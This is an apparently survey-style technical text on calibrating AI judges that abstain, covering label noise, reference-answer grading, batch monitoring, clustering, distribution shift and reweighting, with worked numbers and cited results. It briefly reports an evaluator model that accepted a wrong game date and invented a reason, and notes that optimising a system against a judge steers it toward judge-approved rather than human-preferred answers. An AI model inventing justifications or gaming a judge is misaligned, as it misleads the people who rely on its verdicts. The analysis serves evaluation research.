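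*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves a similar result for prediction sets and concludes that users can generally feel safe with noisy labels unless the noise is adversarial. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) drops the assumptions about how the noise arises and shows that noise can then make a method too cautious or not cautious enough. The two results are compatible because they consider different kinds of noise. For an AI judge, the important question is whether people's mistakes resemble random flips, and the preference for the Tesla paragraph suggests that they often do not. *IntroConformal* also warns that systematic annotator bias, unlike the random flips it considers, could lead to a threshold that is too permissive.

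A company that knows its labelers' error rate could try to correct for it. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the threshold that clean labels would have given, if the labeling mistakes depend only on the true label and not on the item. To apply the same idea to a judge, the company would solve the formula above for w. If 12 percent of labels are wrong at random, a true error rate of 10 percent produces 19.6 percent disagreement, so the company could raise α to 0.196 and accept many more pairs. But if the judge shared all of the labelers' mistakes, the true error rate at that setting could be as high as 31.6 percent.

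*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general correction for judges that mark single outputs as correct or incorrect. It allows people to have different error rates on correct and incorrect outputs, but both rates must be known. Suppose people approve 90 percent of all correct answers and 10 percent of all wrong ones, and they reject about one in seven of the answers that the judge approves. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the correction shows that only 5.7 percent of the judge's approvals are mistaken, because most of the people's rejections were wrong. But if people also approve three quarters of the wrong answers that the judge approves, the same calculation gives 1.1 percent when the truth is still 5.7. The paper states the independence assumption, which has the same role here as shared mistakes have in the range for two-way verdicts.

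When several people label each item, their error rates can also be estimated from the labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) estimates a separate pair of rates for each labeler and uses them to measure how well a model's confidence matches the true labels. On human annotations, the choice of label could reverse the conclusion about whether adjusting the model's confidence had helped. This method, too, assumes that a labeler's mistakes depend only on the true label, so it cannot detect a mistake that every labeler makes because the item is misleading, as the Tesla paragraph may have been.

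### Calibrating against correct answers

Instead of correcting human labels, a company can use questions with known answers, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* does for its true-or-false verdicts. Badshah and colleagues describe the method as calibrating on human labels, but in the experiments, software produces the labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. It does this in three ways. Exact match requires the same string, token F1 requires sufficient overlap in words, and a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, checks whether the answer means the same thing as the reference. The main results use the language model's labels.

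The choice of label greatly affected coverage. The table shows coverage at a 15 percent error limit, with Qwen3-8B answering the questions and Qwen3-14B judging.

| Dataset | Exact match | Token F1 | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 97% | 72% | 98% |
| NQ-Open | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| PopQA | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 3% | 4% | 64% |

Average disagreement stayed within the limit under all three kinds of label, as expected, because the guarantee in each column is for agreement with a different labeler. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gap to string matching, which marks correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently, so a judge that rightly approves such an answer appears to be mistaken. This label noise, which the judge does not share, makes the threshold stricter.

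The language model's labels could err in the other direction. The judge and the labeler come from the same developer's series of models, and if both accept the same wrong answers, the threshold becomes more permissive. Only the labeler sees the reference answer, which should make shared mistakes less common but does not prevent them. *CLEV* (Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) describes an evaluator that was given the correct date of a football game, accepted a different date, and invented a reason.

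Measured error rates for such labels are mostly below those of human raters comparing chatbot answers. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), graduate students checked GPT-4o mini's labels on 1,000 answers to mathematics problems and agreed with 90.9 to 94.8 percent of them, depending on the dataset. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports 4 percent false positives and 1 percent false negatives in a check of 100 verdicts from Gemma-2-27b on HotpotQA, one of the datasets in the table. On mathematics, Gemma had 15 percent false positives and no false negatives, while GPT-4o had 10 percent false negatives and no false positives, and all of these errors concerned units. Newer models do better. In *DocScope* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents, every model tried as a grader agreed with people on more than 96 percent of 150 items.

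The range calculated from d and e also applies here. On NQ-Open the judge disagreed with the language model's labels on 13 percent of accepted answers. If 5 percent of those labels are wrong, the judge's true error rate is between 8 and 18 percent, so it may or may not meet the 15 percent limit. This range is much narrower than the one for a human error rate of 15 or 20 percent, and a company could narrow it further by having people check a sample of the labels against the references.

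For code, the company can run tests instead of relying on contractors who could not tell working programs from failing ones. Most of its log has no such answer key, and even where one exists, it shows whether each answer is correct, not which one a labeler prefers. In the invented-language puzzle, a key would mark both answers wrong, which helps measure the chatbots' accuracy but gives no winner for calibrating a pairwise judge.

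## Does the guarantee hold for new data?

Most of the pairs that the company wants to judge did not exist when its annotators labeled the 500. If the new pairs come from the same log, the guarantee covers them as a whole, but not each batch separately. It does not cover them at all if the chatbots, the users, the annotators or the judge have changed.

### More pairs from the same log

Suppose the true agreement rate at the company's threshold is exactly 90 percent. If the judge accepts 600,000 new pairs from the log, agreement on them will almost certainly be within a tenth of a percentage point of 90 percent. Agreement varies much more in smaller batches.

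| Accepted pairs in the batch | Range of agreement in 95% of batches | Chance of less than 90% | Chance of less than 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% to 100% | 32% | 13% |
| 100 | 84% to 95% | 42% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 47% | practically zero |

These ranges assume the company knows the true rate, which it does not. It can still state a range by adding two chances of failure. With α = δ = 0.10, there is at most a 10 percent chance that the threshold is bad. If the threshold is good, there is at most a 4 percent chance that a batch of 100 accepted pairs has more than 15 disagreements. The company can therefore say, before it draws any labels, that such a batch has at least an 86 percent chance of showing at least 85 percent agreement. Calibrating with δ = 0.01 raises that chance to at least 95 percent.

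A single low batch is weak evidence that the threshold is bad. A company that checks 100 accepted verdicts every week, with a true agreement rate of 90 percent, should expect measured agreement below 90 percent in about 22 weeks a year, and has an 88 percent chance of at least one week below 85 percent. A single high batch is also weak evidence that the threshold is good. If true agreement is only 88 percent, a third of batches of 100 still show 90 percent or more, and at 85 percent one batch in ten does.

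The company learns more by pooling its checks. It needs about 270 labeled verdicts, chosen at random from the accepted ones, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in disagreement from 10 to 15 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Collecting them takes less than three weeks. If the company repeats the test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, just as the chance of an error grows with repeated attempts at calibration.

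### Where the proof needs a single source

The proof of the (α, δ) guarantee uses the disagreement rate R(λ) both as the probability in the binomial distribution of disagreements among the labeled pairs and as the rate at which the judge will disagree with people on future pairs. The two rates are equal only if the labeled and future pairs come from the same source. Jung and colleagues assume this, and so do Badshah and colleagues in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*.

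If the source changes, there are two rates, R_old and R_new. The calibration count follows a binomial distribution with probability R_old, so the test limits R_old but not R_new, the rate the company now needs to limit. The company's certificate is still valid, but only for the old log.

The average guarantees fail at the corresponding step in their proofs, which assumes that the new pair is equally likely to be any of the 501. That assumption is false if the first 500 pairs come from coding questions in March and the new one comes from a medical question in June. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* says that its bounds "may become less tight" after a change of topic or a reworded prompt. That understates the problem, because a bound calculated for one population can be false for another.

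Even a stable source can violate the assumption if the labeled pairs come in clusters. In *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 100 dialogues from each of three collections, so each dialogue gives six pairs to compare, all with the same context. They rightly kept all the pairs from a dialogue on the same side of each random split, but their rule treats each collection's calibration half as up to 300 separate draws when it contains only 50 dialogues. At a limit of 10 percent on the joint rate, the rule allows 9.7 percent of calibration pairs to be accepted and wrong if there are 300 draws, but only 8.2 percent if there are 50.

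In their single-judge results, 12 of the 33 average joint rates were above the 10 percent limit, and the highest was 18.5 percent. Each average covered only five splits, so chance accounts for some of this. Clustering makes chance variation larger, but 18.5 percent seems too far above the limit for chance to explain, even with clustering. A company whose log contains long conversations or a few very active users can avoid clustering by sampling one pair from each conversation or user.

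### How far the rate can move

Suppose the company's log consists of factual questions and requests for advice, and the share of advice requests grows from 40 to 70 percent. For each kind, the judge still accepts the same share of pairs and agrees with people just as often.

| | Share of the old log | Share of the new log | Accepted | Agreement on accepted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 60% | 30% | 80% | 97.5% |
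| Advice | 40% | 70% | 30% | 60% |
| Whole old log | | | 60% | 90% |
| Whole new log | | | 45% | 80% |

The disagreement rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent, though the judge is no worse at either kind of question. In general, the change in the rate equals the change in the hard pairs' share of accepted pairs, multiplied by the gap in disagreement between hard and easy pairs. Here the hard pairs are the advice questions, which grow from 20 to 46.7 percent of accepted pairs, and the gap is 37.5 points, so the rate rises by 10 points.

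This company could have noticed a problem without any labels, because coverage fell from 60 to 45 percent. A change of annotators would not affect coverage. If the company hired people who cared more about accuracy and less about length, the judge's verdicts and confidence scores would stay the same, and only the agreement rate would change.

Changing the judge also voids the guarantee, even if the log and the annotators stay the same. Cheng and colleagues calibrated three models separately, each with its own threshold, and then judged the test pairs by a vote of the three, which had not itself been calibrated. The joint rate was 11.8, 13.9 and 15.4 percent on the three collections, against a limit of 10 percent.

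Their own method calibrates the vote as a whole. It finds a threshold for each model separately, then scales the three thresholds by a common factor until the vote meets the limit. The joint rate stayed within 10 percent on all three collections. Strictly, their proof has a gap, because the method uses the same labels to set both the ratios between the thresholds and the common factor, while the new pair is not used to set the ratios. Estimating the ratios on a separate batch of labels would close the gap.

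If the provider updates the judge or the company rewords the prompt, the company can set a new threshold by running the new judge on the same 500 labeled pairs. It does not have to pay for new labels as long as the log and the annotators have not changed. As with retried prompts, each version adds its own chance δ of a bad threshold. The guarantee also requires that nobody used those 500 labels to build the new version. This requirement may fail if the company calibrates on a public benchmark, since the provider could have trained on it.

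### Tests on unseen models and in other domains

To test the guarantee on new chatbots, Jung and colleagues randomly divided the Chatbot Arena pairs into two sets with no chatbot in common, calibrated the cascade on labels from one set and tested it on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times with δ = 0.1.

| Target agreement | Average agreement | Coverage | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
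| 70% | 73.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The success rate was at least 90.7 percent at every target. Coverage was lower than in the ordinary test, for example 55.4 percent instead of 63.2 percent at the 85 percent target. This is useful evidence for a company that calibrates on answers from some chatbots and then has to judge answers from others of the same generation.

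This experiment is much weaker evidence about next year's chatbots. The calibration and test sets come from one platform and one period, with the same community of users, the same kinds of questions and the same versions of the judges. The random division also makes the change milder than a real one. A set of chatbots that is hard to judge is as likely to end up on the calibration side as on the test side, so the effects tend to cancel out over 1,000 runs. But if newer chatbots give answers that are harder to tell apart, a company that calibrated on older ones faces the harder set every time.

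The averages in the table are also puzzling. If each set contains half of the chatbots, about half of the 5,200 pairs compare chatbots from different sets and must be dropped, leaving roughly 1,300 for testing. At the 90 percent target, the judges accepted about 400 of these, and agreement on so few pairs should vary by more than a point from run to run. Yet nine runs in ten reached the target, while average agreement was only a tenth of a point above it. Either the failed runs were far below the target (nearly nine points on average, if the successful runs were typically one point above it), or agreement varied far less than it should have. Jung and colleagues give no range for this test. Failures that large would matter to a user, because the theorem doesn't limit how far below the target a run can fall.

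Later work on abstaining judges has mostly not tested this. In SCOPE, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* and *Localize-Then-Decide*, the calibration and test items always come from the same benchmark. *Localize-Then-Decide* reports consistent results on four benchmarks, which shows that the method works in several domains. But it calibrates separately on each benchmark, so the results don't show that a threshold from one domain works in another.

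One of the baselines in SCOPE comes closer to such a test, though it wasn't designed as one. Badshah and colleagues report that a fixed token-probability cutoff of 0.9 kept Llama-3.1-70B within the 10 percent disagreement limit on RewardBench but led to 18.4 percent disagreement on MT-Bench. In a typical calibration half of 1,000 RewardBench pairs, the judge would accept about 845 and disagree with the labels on about 79, which satisfies SCOPE's rule for a 10 percent limit. A company that certified the cutoff on RewardBench and then used it on MT-Bench would have had nearly twice the disagreement it asked for. The company would have had little warning from coverage, the share of pairs the judge accepts, which was 84.5 percent on RewardBench and 80.9 percent on MT-Bench.

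In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models, including Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, that pick one option from a list, such as the topic of a news story. The labels were the datasets' answer keys, so the results concern correctness, not human preference. They set thresholds with the same kind of fixed-sequence test as Jung and colleagues, at δ = 0.1 and an error limit of 10 percent. Then they changed the domain, the frequency of the correct options, or the list of options itself.

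The measured error rate exceeded the limit in 5 to 15 of 27 tests when the confidence score was the model's highest option probability, and in 3 to 5 when it was a score that Saeed and colleagues had trained to predict errors. If the source of the data had not changed, δ would allow a bad threshold in about three of 27 tests on average. The trained score came close to that, perhaps because its training and calibration data included two unrelated datasets to imitate a change of source. The 27 tests are combinations of test conditions and random seeds, so they are not independent, and 3 is not much different from 5. Saeed and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for changes that the calibration data did not include, and say that none is possible.

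They also tried to detect the change from the inputs alone. An early version of their score treated inputs far from the calibration data as risky, but it failed on knowledge questions that resembled the calibration data and that the model answered wrongly with high confidence. Their final version uses the distance only to choose among several thresholds for each input, and this made little difference. Monitoring the model's answers worked better when the frequency of the correct options shifted. A test on how often the model picked each option detected 95 to 99 percent of the shifts that monitors based on confidence or on the inputs missed. The company could likewise track how often its judge prefers each chatbot, although a change in that figure may only mean that one chatbot has improved.

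### Reweighting when the change is known

The company need not give up the guarantee if it knows how the inputs have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that conformal prediction still works if each calibration item counts in proportion to how much more common it has become. The weight of an item x is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new source) / (frequency of x in the old source).

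In the proof, the probability that labeled pair i is the new one changes from 1/501 to w_i / (w_1 + … + w_500 + w_new), where w_new is the weight of the new pair.

In the example with facts and advice, each factual question has weight 30/60 = 0.5 and each request for advice has weight 70/40 = 1.75. Suppose the 500 labeled pairs match the old log exactly. The judge accepts 240 factual pairs with 6 disagreements and 60 advice pairs with 24 disagreements, so the unweighted disagreement rate is 30/300, or 10 percent. Weighting gives 3 + 42 = 45 disagreements among 120 + 105 = 225 accepted pairs, or 20 percent, which is the correct rate for the new log. The company learns from its old labels that the threshold is no longer safe.

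The weighted count is not binomial, so the Clopper–Pearson test does not apply to it directly. A company that wants an (α, δ) guarantee can instead randomly discard some of its labeled pairs. It keeps every advice pair and keeps each factual pair with a probability of 0.5/1.75, or two in seven. This loses more than two fifths of the labels, but the remaining pairs, about 286 of the 500, are independent draws from the new log, so the usual test is valid.

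Both versions need three things to be true:

- The company must know the weights, at least up to a common factor. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest estimating them from a large set of unlabeled new inputs, which the company has. It could train a classifier to tell old pairs from new ones and use the classifier's odds as weights, but errors in these estimates make the guarantee approximate.
- For any given pair, the judge's verdict and the probability of each human label must be the same as before. Reweighting cannot correct for new annotators or for an updated judge.
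- Every kind of pair in the new log must also occur in the old one. If the old log contained no medical questions, the company has no labeled pairs to weight more heavily.

Weights are hard to estimate for whole questions and answers because almost every text is unique. Weighting by topic is easier, but it is correct only if the pairs within each topic have not changed. If the new requests for advice are also harder than the old ones, the weighted rate of 20 percent is too low. Training a system to score well with the judge violates the same-source assumption more seriously, because it steers the system toward answers the judge accepts with high confidence, whether or not people would prefer them.

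When the company does not know what has changed, it needs new labels. Cheng and colleagues propose that users track the ratios between their judges' thresholds over a rolling window and recalibrate when these drift too far. They call this cheap because it involves no training. But each threshold depends on human labels, so the monitoring requires a steady supply of newly labeled pairs. A company that already checks 100 accepted verdicts a week has some of these labels. To reset the threshold, it must also label a random sample of the pairs on which the judge abstained, because the accepted pairs alone cannot show whether a looser threshold would now be safe.
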